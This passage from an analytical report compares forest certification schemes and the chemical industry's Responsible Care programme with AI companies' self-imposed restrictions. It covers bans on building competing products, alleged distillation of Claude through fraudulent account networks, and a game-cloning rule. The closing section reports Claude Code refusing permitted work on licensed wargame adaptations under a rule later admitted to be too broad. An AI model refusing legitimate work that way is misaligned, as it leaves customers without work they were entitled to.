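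In the United States, campaigners focused on well-known brands, which had more to lose from a protest than a sawmill did. After protests organised by the Rainforest Action Network, the retailer Home Depot promised in 1999 to give preference to certified wood. Greenpeace campaigned for almost five years against Kimberly-Clark, the maker of Kleenex, until the company agreed in 2009 to a policy that favoured FSC fibre. Neither company owned the forests, and each passed the pressure on to its suppliers, who had to decide which label would satisfy the buyer.

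Cashore used three kinds of legitimacy from organisation studies to explain why these audiences accept a programme. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on self-interest, moral legitimacy on the belief that the programme is right, and cognitive legitimacy on people being so used to the programme that they can hardly imagine doing without it. Pragmatic support is probably the easiest to win and to lose. A producer that joined FSC only to keep a customer has good reason to leave once the customer accepts a cheaper label. SFI and PEFC therefore only needed buyers to treat the labels as interchangeable, not to believe that their rules were better than FSC's.

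FSC was in a more awkward position. It could lose producers to rival schemes if it tightened its rules, but relaxing them to attract producers risked losing the environmental groups whose approval made the label valuable.

Bernstein and Cashore (2007) thought that a programme could eventually get beyond this sort of bargaining, when companies and campaigners became a community that accepts "shared rule as appropriate and justified" and commercial calculation alone no longer explained why they complied. The figures on double certification suggest that many forest owners had not reached that point, since an owner who believed in one programme's right to make the rules would need the other's certificate only to satisfy customers. In mid-2017, 71.1 million hectares were certified under both FSC and a PEFC-endorsed programme, according to PEFC (2018), whose head attributed this to buyers' demands.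 PEFC (2021) published a joint estimate of about 95 million hectares for mid-2020.

Governments are also more involved in certification than the phrase "non-state" suggests. *Indicator sustainable forestry*, from Germany's environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), shows PEFC's share of German forest at just under 70 percent until 2019 and at 79.3 percent in 2024. The agency attributes the rise mainly to a pandemic-era forest subsidy that the federal government linked to certification. Meidinger (2006), in *The Administrative Law of Global Private-Public Regulation*, had already described certification as voluntary in name but increasingly mandatory in practice. An increase in certified area is therefore weak evidence that more people believe in certification.

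Large business customers could put similar pressure on an AI company, though not necessarily in the same direction, because software buyers are more likely to ask for fewer restrictions than for more.

### How far the rivals caught up

SFI changed greatly under criticism. At first, its member companies reported their compliance privately to the trade association, and the Rainforest Action Network and Greenpeace attacked SFI for secrecy and for ignoring outsiders. SFI later accredited independent auditors and gave environmental and social representatives the same weight on its board as business. Since 2010, it has required certified companies to publish their audit results. Mena and Palazzo concluded that SFI had nearly matched FSC on input legitimacy, but only after about ten years. They rated it lower on output legitimacy, partly because outside checks were still optional when they wrote.

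The programmes' forest management requirements did not converge in the same way. In *Do Private Regulations 'Ratchet Up?'*, Judge-Lord, McDermott and Cashore (2020) compared how detailed and demanding FSC's and SFI's rules became over time. Both programmes became more prescriptive, FSC more so than SFI, a pattern they call "upwardly divergent". FSC's additions were also more likely to impose costs on companies, while many of SFI's might even benefit them.

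Critics had therefore pushed the industry programme to improve, which would be unexpected if it were only greenwashing. But SFI moved furthest on the changes that cost its members least. A timber company gives up less by accepting an environmentalist on the board than by leaving valuable trees standing. By the logic of costly signals, SFI's governance changes are rather weak evidence of its motives compared with rules that reduce a member's harvest.

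FSC certifies less forest than PEFC. By 2023 it had certified 60.1 million hectares in North America, against 163.7 million for PEFC's programmes, according to *Forest loss persists despite certification and protection* (Taylor, Evans and Lindenmayer, 2026). Worldwide, FSC's area grew by 7.4 percent in 2025 but remained below the 200 million hectares it had in 2019, mainly because it suspended certificates in Russia and Belarus after the invasion of Ukraine. PEFC also suspended its Russian certificates but made up the loss elsewhere. Its area then fell by 1.2 million hectares over 2025, according to Wood Central's *More Than 7 Per Cent of the World's Forests Are Now PEFC-Certified*. The two totals can't be added together because so much forest has both certificates.

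### Does certification protect forests?

Comparing certified forests with uncertified ones can't by itself show whether certification works. Owners who already manage their forests well are the most likely to apply, because they have to change the least, so their forests would look better even if certification did nothing.

Blackman, Goff and Rivera Planter (2015), in *Does Eco-certification Stem Tropical Deforestation?*, tried to remove this bias in Mexico. They followed 3,010 forest management units from 2001 to 2012, 64 of which held an FSC certificate at some point, and measured clearing from satellite images. Leaving out control variables such as rainfall and population density, their main model was

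*Y* = *a* + *b* + *cD*.

*Y* is the percentage of a forest cleared in a given year. The term *a* covers the forest's fixed traits, such as its terrain or a careful manager, and *b* covers whatever affected all forests that year. *D* is 1 if the forest was certified and 0 if not, so *c* is the effect of certification. The researchers also matched each certified forest with the four most similar uncertified ones in its region and, in a further test, compared only forests that had been certified at some time.

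They looked separately at the first five-year certificate, at the two years before an owner received it and at single years afterwards, and could not rule out an effect of zero in any of them. The published version, by Blackman, Rivera-Planter and Goff (2018), reports the same result. Certification may still have had a modest effect that they could not detect, because only 457 of the 18,103 yearly observations came from certified forests and some certificates covered just part of a forest.

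A likely explanation is that the groups that promoted FSC in Mexico deliberately began with forests that were already well run, where there was little deforestation to prevent. Blackman and other colleagues examined more than 1,000 corrective action requests to 35 Mexican forests and found that most concerned minor procedural matters. Mexico may not be typical, because a different team looked at 129 certified forests in 21 countries and found that most requests there required real changes on the ground.

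Results from other countries are mixed. Dröge and colleagues list studies that found a 13 percent reduction in the conversion of natural forest to plantations in Chile, and less forest loss around certified logging concessions in Indonesia. Effects in Peru and Cameroon were tiny and appeared in only one of the regions studied. In Sweden neither FSC nor PEFC reduced forest degradation, and in northern Russia large-scale clearcutting was about as common in certified forests as elsewhere.

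Dröge and colleagues then tested whether countries with more certified forest lost less forest. Across more than 113 countries from 2005 to 2019, they found no significant association for either programme after controlling for income, population and corruption. Taylor and colleagues reached the same conclusion for 2013 to 2023. FSC highlights a more favourable study by Inoussa Boubacar and Yaya Sissoko, who linked certification to greater forest cover in 70 countries. That study used figures that governments report about their own forests, whereas the other two used satellite data, which is harder to skew.

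National forest loss is a hard test for a voluntary label, however, because farmers clear much of the forest that disappears, and a logging company's certificate does not bind them. Certification began as a response to tropical deforestation, yet only 13.5 million of FSC's hectares, under 8 percent, are in the tropics. Taylor and colleagues also cite an earlier study that found signs of forest loss shifting into uncertified areas.

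The best evidence in FSC's favour concerns animals. In *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC*, Zwerts, Sterck and colleagues (2024) paired each of seven certified logging concessions in Gabon and the Republic of Congo with an uncertified one in a similar location. Automatic cameras at 474 places took nearly 1.3 million photos of 55 mammal species.

The cameras recorded mammals 1.5 times as often in the certified concessions. The ratio was 2.7 for animals over 100 kilograms, 3.5 for those between 10 and 30 kilograms, and 2.5 for forest elephants. Species under 10 kilograms showed no difference. This pattern is consistent with hunting being the cause, since hunters prefer large animals, which recover slowly. The team also found fewer signs of hunting on certified land. Logging roads let hunters into remote forest, but certified companies close old roads,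 forbid workers to transport wild meat, provide other meat and pay for ranger patrols.

Seven pairs is a small sample, and one certified company refused to let the researchers in. They also had no counts from before certification, so some certified concessions may already have had more elephants. Still, the certified concession had more large animals in every pair, and the team found no difference in terrain or distance to settlements that would explain this. FSC certification seems to have the most effect where it requires a company to do something specific that the company controls, such as closing a road.

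Better data would help settle the matter. *Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives on Sustainability* (de Bakker, Rasche and Ponte, 2019), a review of 293 articles on certification and similar initiatives, found that compliance figures were hard to get and effects hard to isolate. Dröge and colleagues had no detailed public data on where certified forests lie. FSC did not release a tool for forest managers to add their forests' boundaries to a public map until September 2025.

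### Complaints and a founder's departure

FSC's most damaging critics were its allies in the environmental movement. In 2002 the Rainforest Foundation, a campaign group, argued that FSC had left monitoring to auditors who were unreliable and did not respect its principles. In March 2018 Greenpeace International, a founding member, let its membership lapse, though WWF, another large environmental organisation, stayed. Greenpeace said it no longer trusted FSC to protect forests consistently, especially where governments are weak and corruption is common, and it called for more openness about where certified forests are.

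One of Greenpeace's main concerns was intact forest landscapes, large areas with almost no human disturbance. In 2014, FSC's members voted to protect most of this land within certified forests. FSC then ran pilot projects in Brazil, Canada, Peru and the Republic of Congo. By 2025, members were still discussing how to carry out the vote, and FSC staff were proposing a different approach because the old one took too much work to repeat across a country.

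Greenpeace International's departure did not cause an exodus of producers, and FSC still covered more than 200 million hectares in 2019. Big buyers kept asking for the label. This fits Cashore's account fairly well: a programme can lose moral support from an important audience and keep its market, at least for a while. So the certified area would have been a poor indicator of what campaigners thought.

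### Broad participation and strict rules

One explanation for such slow progress is that FSC has to please too many people. Kruuse, Tangbæk and colleagues (2019) describe the general problem in *Navigating Input and Output Legitimacy in Multi-stakeholder Initiatives*. Input legitimacy requires a wide range of organisations with different interests, but building and running a joint programme is costly, and each would prefer that others did the work. The likely result is a programme with modest ambitions, which lowers its output legitimacy.

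Kruuse and colleagues draw their evidence from the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, not from forestry. A small group of founders and other long-standing members did a disproportionate share of its work. Kruuse and colleagues call them "institutional stewards" and argue that they can reconcile wide membership with results, but that this leaves power unequal. In an earlier post, *Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives and Legitimacy* (2018), Kruuse names FSC among the initiatives that one type of member may dominate despite their diverse membership. Organisations that pay for a programme want something in return, and those with money to spare are mostly in the North.

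FSC's 2025 General Assembly gives some idea of how much work it takes to reach agreement. Members debated 49 motions over several months, voted on 36 and passed 16. The chambers may have blocked ambitious ideas or filtered out bad ones, and the counts alone don't show which.

Participation can also make rules work better, which is the reply to Kruuse and colleagues. *Hard Choices, Soft Law* (Kirton and Trebilcock, 2004), a book on voluntary standards, treats legitimacy as necessary but not sufficient for a certification scheme to work, especially where no state can force anyone to comply. A strict rule does not protect forests if no producer accepts it. Mena and Palazzo add that openness makes companies more likely to follow a standard, because outsiders can catch those that do not. Campaign groups with a vote also have a reason to check for violations.

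Comparing FSC and SFI supports this reply. FSC has broader participation but the stricter standard, so broad participation doesn't reliably weaken rules. This is surely partly because environmental groups founded FSC and wrote its first principles before most companies joined. Who takes part and who joined first seem to matter more than how many take part.

### Who counts as affected

Forest certification affects several groups, who judge it by different criteria. Forest owners pay for the audits and change how they log, often without getting a higher price for their timber. Retailers use the label mainly to protect themselves from protests, and their suppliers bear most of the cost. Campaign groups don't pay for certification but can ruin its reputation. People who live in or near the forest may have the most at stake and the least influence on the market. At an FSC meeting in Jakarta in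 June 2025, communities harmed by deforestation urged the organization to speed up its scheme for making companies repair past damage.

An AI company's customers have to follow its rules, as forest owners do, but they can also take their money elsewhere, as retailers can. The people a restriction is meant to protect, such as the patients of a hospital that a hacker might attack, are often not customers. They have no equivalent of FSC's social chamber, and they would seldom know that a restriction had protected them.

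## The chemical industry's self-policing programme

From 1988 until 2005, American chemical companies ran a safety and pollution programme called Responsible Care without requiring the yearly outside audits that certified forests get. They hoped it would make their plants cleaner and safer and regain the public's trust. For most of that time, the US government also collected figures on what each plant released, so economists could later check how member companies had done.

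### From one page to a condition of membership

Responsible Care began in Canada, where accidents at other companies were hurting the reputations of chemical companies that had nothing to do with them. In the early 1980s, Dow Canada measured how people's opinions of it varied with distance from its plants. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report in *Responsible Care* (2004) that people within six kilometres had specific opinions about Dow, while people farther away judged it by their image of the whole industry. An explosion at another company's plant could therefore damage Dow's reputation, however well Dow ran its own.

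The Canadian Chemical Producers' Association wrote a one-page statement of good intentions in 1979. It was not binding, but several members still balked at signing, partly because their lawyers feared that a judge might hold them to it after an accident. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The association made signing the statement a condition of membership that year. Experts from member companies then drafted six detailed codes, and a panel of 12 unpaid outsiders, including environmental and labour advocates, repeatedly sent the drafts back for revision.

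Bhopal alarmed American executives for the same reason. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* quotes a Dow vice president who said that even the best performer in the world would be hurt if another company had an accident. The US trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched its own version of the programme in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. By 2000 the industry had versions in 45 countries.

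The founders openly hoped to head off regulation, but they could still have been sincere, since a company with a good record had good reason to want other companies' plants to stop leaking. Jennifer Nash observed in a chapter for the National Academies that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries that people think lack self-control, can't be trusted or are inherently unsafe.

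### What members promised

American members accepted ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices, in areas such as emergency plans, pollution, worker safety and transport. King and Lenox pointed out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the codes prescribed practices but not results. The pollution code required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but did not specify how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

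Each company graded its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association had a policy of expelling persistent offenders but had expelled nobody. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because antitrust rules, which had badly hurt ASME, also limit how far competitors may punish one another. The association relied mostly on embarrassing laggards in front of other executives.

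Members had also promised to tell the public about their policies. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, phoned 192 member plants with nine questions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 percent responded, and only 17 percent of those answered all nine. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996. When the campaigners repeated the survey two years later, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to share the information the programme required.

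Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified a collective action problem in the programme. Suppose a cleaner process costs a company $1 million, and the resulting improvement in the industry's reputation is worth $5 million to all chemical companies combined. A giant that receives 30 percent of the benefit gains $1.5 million, so it adopts the process. A small company that receives 1 percent gains $50,000, so it would rather let the giant pay. The small company can free-ride because nobody can exclude it from the benefit of a shared safety reputation.

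### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox tested the programme using data from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which larger plants must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They followed 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned roughly a third of the plants.

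A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so King and Lenox calculated a plant's emissions as

*E* = *w*₁*e*₁ + *w*₂*e*₂ + … + *w*₂₄₆*e*₂₄₆.

Each *e* is the number of pounds released of one of 246 chemicals, and each *w* is that chemical's toxicity weight. They based the weights on the government's thresholds for reporting spills, which are one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. For every year and every branch of the industry, they estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate. They then compared how members' and non-members' scores changed from year to year, allowing for differences such as size and how well known the company was.

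Members started out dirtier than comparable firms and then improved more slowly. The difference in their rate of improvement was small, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where firms' scores had a standard deviation of 0.8. The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade. But members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while the rest of the industry began to improve faster.

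King and Lenox called the evidence that members improved more slowly weak. When they controlled for each firm's fixed traits, the difference was no longer statistically significant, largely because this method relies only on firms that joined or left during the study. Members may also have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more carefully. It is safer to say that King and Lenox found no sign that membership helped than to say that membership did harm.

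King and Lenox suggested that the label had worked as a "smoke screen". Without a common programme, companies would have responded to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could have learned something from the differences. The common label made weak firms look much like strong ones, and after an accident a weak firm could say it had followed accepted practice. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses two versions of this danger, adverse selection, in which poor performers join to disguise their records, and moral hazard, in which members stop trying once they have the label. However, King and Lenox found no rush of dirty firms into the programme, or of clean firms out of it, after 1990.

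As in the forest studies, members had chosen to join, and here that could have biased the comparison in either direction. For instance, firms that found pollution hard to reduce may have joined to get technical help, making the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias by predicting membership partly from the characteristics of a firm's other plants, which should not directly affect pollution at the plant they were studying. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but that pressure does not directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

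Their data covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants owned by non-members, while pollution across all the plants fell by about 4 percent a year. The exact size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, measured pollution per employee and found an increase of 7 to 9 percent in only some versions of the model. Neither the draft nor the later paper found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

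The Canadian figures look better. Members there cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63 percent between 1992 and 1999. Officials and environmental advocates told Moffet and colleagues that Responsible Care had helped get all members, not only the leaders, to make cuts. But government reporting rules and legal limits also played a part, and members made more than 90 percent of Canada's chemicals, so there were few non-members to compare them with.

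### Fewer accidents, perhaps, and calmer investors

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a more favourable result on accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* covers 304 accidents between 1988 and 2001 that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Members' plants had 1.59 such accidents a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12 at other plants. But after correcting for the kinds of firm that joined, the economists estimated that membership had prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69 percent reduction. This estimate was significant only at the lenient 10 percent level, and a second method, which matched similar plants, gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents a year per 100 plants. They found no significant effect on fatal accidents.

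They explain the difference between accidents and pollution by arguing that preventing accidents saves companies money. An explosion brings lawsuits and higher insurance costs, and a company can often prevent one by getting managers to pay attention, which an annual report signed by the chief executive might encourage. Cutting toxic releases usually takes new equipment and may earn the company nothing, since the law did not restrict several of the chemicals. If this is right, Responsible Care worked best where it reminded companies of their own interests. Even that benefit may not have lasted. Li and colleagues fitted a similar model to data from 1995–2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents.

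The programme seems to have protected the industry's reputation, at least among investors. Barnett and King measured how the share prices of other chemical firms moved in the five days after each of 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. An accident at one firm hurt the others more after Bhopal, and less once Responsible Care existed. Accidents at member firms in particular did less damage to the rest of the industry, which suggests that the programme itself had some effect, although fading memories of Bhopal could explain some of the recovery. Members had conducted thousands of plant tours, and the association had spent millions on advertising. The industry got some of the benefit expected from output legitimacy, although the research on pollution found no better results.

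### Outside auditors

By 2002 government regulation had caught up with the programme's requirements, outsiders were losing interest and some companies had begun to distance themselves from it. That June the association approved mandatory certification by independent auditors. Members needed it from 2005, with a first round due by the end of 2007 and renewal every three years after that. Outside research apparently contributed to the change. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's work with a direct role. At the time, the association answered the criticism by pointing to its reforms. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes its statement that a "modernized management system" had replaced the old codes.

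Two studies found no discernible effect from certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from members' and other plants before and after certification began, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made the same comparison for accidents at 1,136 plants. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected. This is less likely for emissions, which plants report every year.

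The auditors certified a company's management practices, but a plant can have excellent procedures for reducing emissions without reducing them much. The audits were also weakly enforced. Li and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply. The association also refused, despite repeated calls and emails, to tell them which firms had belonged to the programme.

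American nuclear plant operators had a self-policing body with stronger backing. King and Lenox report that it twice gave the federal regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. They proposed that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can both judge a company's performance and penalise it. Responsible Care's founders seem to have been sincere and its text was sensible, but neither produced a detectable cut in pollution while no outsider was checking compliance. Audits of companies' management systems did not solve this problem.

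### The neighbours and everyone else

In the United States, industry polls showed favourable opinion of chemical companies falling from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and this decline was the reason for the programme. The Canadian association's later polls kept finding low confidence. In a 1999 survey, the public valued the industry's products and jobs but rated it no better than fair at minimising risks to health and the environment. Moffet and colleagues think the programme may have stopped the steep decline in trust of the early and mid-1980s without reversing it.

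People near the plants seem to have been easier to persuade. In 1994 Canada had added outside checks by teams that included industry experts, a member of the national advisory panel and someone from the local community. Company officials said the community members were "blown away" by the experience, and Moffet and colleagues found wide agreement that local relations had improved. Much of this evidence comes from the industry, and a poll of the neighbours would be better. But it fits Dow's finding about the six kilometres, since people who live beside a plant can judge the company by what it does, while people farther away mostly hear about the industry after an accident.

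Members also damaged the programme's reputation. The chemical company Tioxide belonged to the programme in 1995, when it received the largest penalty ever imposed under Canada's federal environmental legislation. Expelling an offender would protect the programme's credibility, but the association would lose its influence over a company that could still discredit the rest of the industry. It did ask one member to leave, for neglecting public outreach. At the same time, the association was lobbying against giving the government stronger environmental powers and citing Responsible Care as a reason not to regulate its members. Critics could object to this use of the programme even if they accepted that it had achieved something. David Bennett of the Canadian Labour Congress said the lobbying made outsiders cynical about the programme's purpose.

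### How one AI company's position differs

An AI company that restricts its own model doesn't have to persuade 180 competitors to comply. Because its rules mainly bind its customers, its unchecked promise is instead that it enforces those rules as it says, including against large customers and its own staff.

Customers can usually tell AI companies apart, much as Dow's neighbours could tell Dow from the rest of the industry. People who don't use the products have less reason to distinguish between the companies, and a disaster involving one company's model could bring regulation on all of them. A cautious company then has the same free-rider problem as Dow, because it bears the burden of restrictions that protect the whole industry's reputation. It also has a disadvantage that Dow didn't, since the customers it turns away can go to a less cautious rival.

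Outsiders also have less data on AI companies' restrictions than they had on Responsible Care. King and Lenox could test that programme only because the law made every large plant, member or not, report its emissions in the same way, and they warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. No comparable public inventory lists what people tried to do with each company's AI models and what the restrictions stopped. Researchers can send test requests and see which ones a classifier blocks, but they would need the company's own records to learn whether the classifier has prevented any real attacks.

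## Bans on using a model to build competing products

Klyman's survey found that many AI companies forbid customers to use a model to build a rival to it, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had versions of this ban in 2026. The commercial motive is clear because the clauses explicitly refer to competition. Since 2025, American companies have also cited national security as a reason to keep certain rivals away from their models, and China's government calls that justification a pretext.

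### What the clauses forbid

Anthropic's commercial terms contain the broadest of these clauses. Customers may not use its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic approves. Google and OpenAI ban only the development of competing models. According to the Brookings commentary *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026), Google's customers may not use its services "to develop models that compete with the Services", and OpenAI's may not use its models' output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI".

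The difference matters to companies that build on someone else's model without training their own. Suppose a start-up sells a contract-checking tool that runs on Claude, Anthropic's model. After Anthropic released its own tools for legal work in February 2026, it could have treated the start-up as a competitor, although neither the start-up's tool nor its agreement with Anthropic had changed. Anthropic's terms for schools contain the same clause, though few schools are likely to build a product that competes with Claude.

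Meta, which lets anyone download the weights of its Llama models, has instead loosened its ban. Its 2023 licence for Llama 2 forbade developers to use the model or its output to improve any other large language model. The 2024 licence for Llama 3.1 dropped the ban and only required developers to put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. Meta had less to protect because its main business wasn't selling access to Llama.

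Brookings describes three cases in which Anthropic enforced its ban. In 2025, Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a start-up whose coding app ran on Claude, when OpenAI was about to buy it. Anthropic's chief science officer said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic was also building up its own coding tool, Claude Code, for the same customers. That August, Anthropic cut off OpenAI, which had been comparing Claude with its own models in coding, writing and safety before launching GPT-5. In January 2026, it blocked Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, which had been using Claude through the coding tool Cursor to speed up its own model development.

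### How distillation works

The clauses also forbid distillation, a cheaper way to compete in which a company trains its model on another model's answers. For example, a company that wants a model to fix software bugs could send a leading model 100,000 pieces of faulty code and save every correction. It would then train its own model to produce the same corrections when given the same code. The resulting model would imitate some of the leading model's abilities, though the company never obtained the leading model's weights.

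The leading model can also act as a grader. The company's own model attempts a task many times, the leading model scores the attempts, and training reinforces whatever scored well. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls the technique "widely used and legitimate" but objects to competitors using it without permission.

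Distillation threatens a company's investment because the copier pays for answers but not for the research behind them. At an assumed price of 10 cents per exchange, a million exchanges would cost $100,000. Brookings cites a J.P. Morgan estimate that AI products must bring in $650 billion a year for investors to earn a reasonable return on the world's planned AI infrastructure. Investors are unlikely to earn that return if competitors can sell similar abilities for much less. The copier still needs a capable model to start from, skilled staff and a lot of computing power, so reproducing a leading model would cost more than $100,000.

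### Companies controlled from China

Anthropic did not sell Claude in China, but Chinese companies were getting access through subsidiaries in other countries. In September 2025 Anthropic closed this route by excluding any company that firms from an unsupported region control, including through direct or indirect ownership of more than half of it (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). A Singapore software firm whose Chinese parent owns 60 percent of it therefore loses access, whoever its customers are. The Decoder named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the groups the rule could affect.

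Anthropic mainly argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, so their use of Claude could help the military. But it also warned that they might distil its models and use them "to compete globally with trusted technology companies headquartered in the United States". It thus presented commercial rivalry as part of the security problem. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for technological sanctions on China.

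TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the rule's possible effect on revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described the rule as the first limit a US AI company had placed on sales to China.

The rule is a fairly good costly signal, but Anthropic's motives were mixed. It may have hoped for less military use of Claude, less distillation by competitors, and more goodwill in Washington. The cost makes it hard to believe that the rule was only for show, but it doesn't show how much Anthropic was motivated by concern for national security and how much by concern for its own lead.

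The announcement also offered no way for a Chinese-owned company to show that it was harmless. A games studio that had never trained a model lost access along with the AI labs. Anthropic reported five months later that determined labs had still gained access through resellers, who ran large networks of fraudulent accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. The rule was probably more effective at keeping out companies willing to obey it than the ones Anthropic feared most.

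### Sixteen million exchanges

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | What it wanted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship |
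| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, and the ability to use tools and operate a computer |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and tool use |

MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek for about 1 percent. Anthropic said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic identified the laboratories from internet addresses, shared payment methods and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that other companies had seen the same behaviour on their platforms. But Anthropic did not publish the underlying logs, so outsiders largely had to trust its account.

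The post gave both kinds of reason: distillation lets competitors acquire abilities for a fraction of the time and money, and it produces models that are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as bioweapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic also made the political argument that the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories depended in significant part on American models. Critics had cited that progress as evidence that US controls on chip exports were failing.

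None of the three had answered by the time TechInformed reported the accusation. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. The dispute grew in July, when President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

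A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a world record. The short interval makes it unlikely that K3 owed most of its ability to Fable 5. But Anthropic described 1 July as the day Fable 5 "returns globally", so people had used it before then, and Moonshot could also have learned from earlier Claude models. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes AI experts who called the charge "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. If they are right, "theft" is the wrong word, although the laboratories may have broken a contract and lied about who they were.

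Three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, repeated the accusation in September and extended it to Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. China's Ministry of Commerce called it groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington suppressed Chinese companies "under the pretext of countering distillation". *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, also reports the ministry's claim that many US companies had distilled Chinese models. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September.

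Many developers went on using the Chinese models. Chen and Li report that nearly 200 American start-ups urged their government not to cut off access to open ones, and on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Chinese models were used more than American ones for 19 weeks in a row. Those developers may have wanted low prices, so their choices show that the accusations didn't put them off, but not that they thought the accusations were false.

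### Game clones and reverse engineering

In late October 2026 Anthropic also restricted the use of Claude to clone video games, this time to protect other companies' products. Hobbyists had been using Claude to take games apart and rebuild them, a job that used to take years. Bhutia's *Why Anthropic Stopped Claude From Cloning Games* describes a mash-up that lets Spider-Man swing through Batman's Gotham, and versions of World of Warcraft and Call of Duty that run in a web browser. Such work can preserve games that no longer run on current machines. But Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering* also reports that extortionists threatened to turn developers' demos into complete games before the developers could finish their own.

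Under the new rule, Claude Code was to build original games but not recreate a specific existing one, even under another name. Claude Code's list of changes didn't mention the rule, and users had to discover it themselves. *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations* (Parreno, 2026) relays a user's finding that Anthropic had sent the rule from its servers around 27 October, with no setting to turn it off. After the user published the text, Addy Osmani, an Anthropic engineer, confirmed it on X. *Anthropic Clamps Down On AI Game Clones In Strict Claude Update* (Leong, 2026) quotes the explanation that "using Claude to infringe IP is against our usage policy".

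One complaint came from the owner of Conflict Simulations, which makes personalised digital versions of board wargames for people who own the games. *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's support bot told the owner the policy had no exceptions. The owner appealed and asked for a way to verify professionals. Claude had kept working on these projects after Anthropic introduced the rule, and refused only once the owner asked it whether the rule applied. Customers can't learn much about a rule's limits if asking about them changes how it is applied. Another user wrote that the work was no different from any other unauthorised copy unless it was for the rights holders.

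Anthropic relaxed the rule within about a week. According to *Claude Code 2.1.317放宽游戏开发限制* (2026), on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), Osmani admitted that the rule had been too broad. Users could now name an existing game to describe how theirs should play. Claude would still refuse to make a direct copy, and would instead suggest an original game with a similar feel. Tom's Hardware also reported the change in *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban*. Anthropic changed the restriction because users gave good reasons, though they had no say before it took effect.

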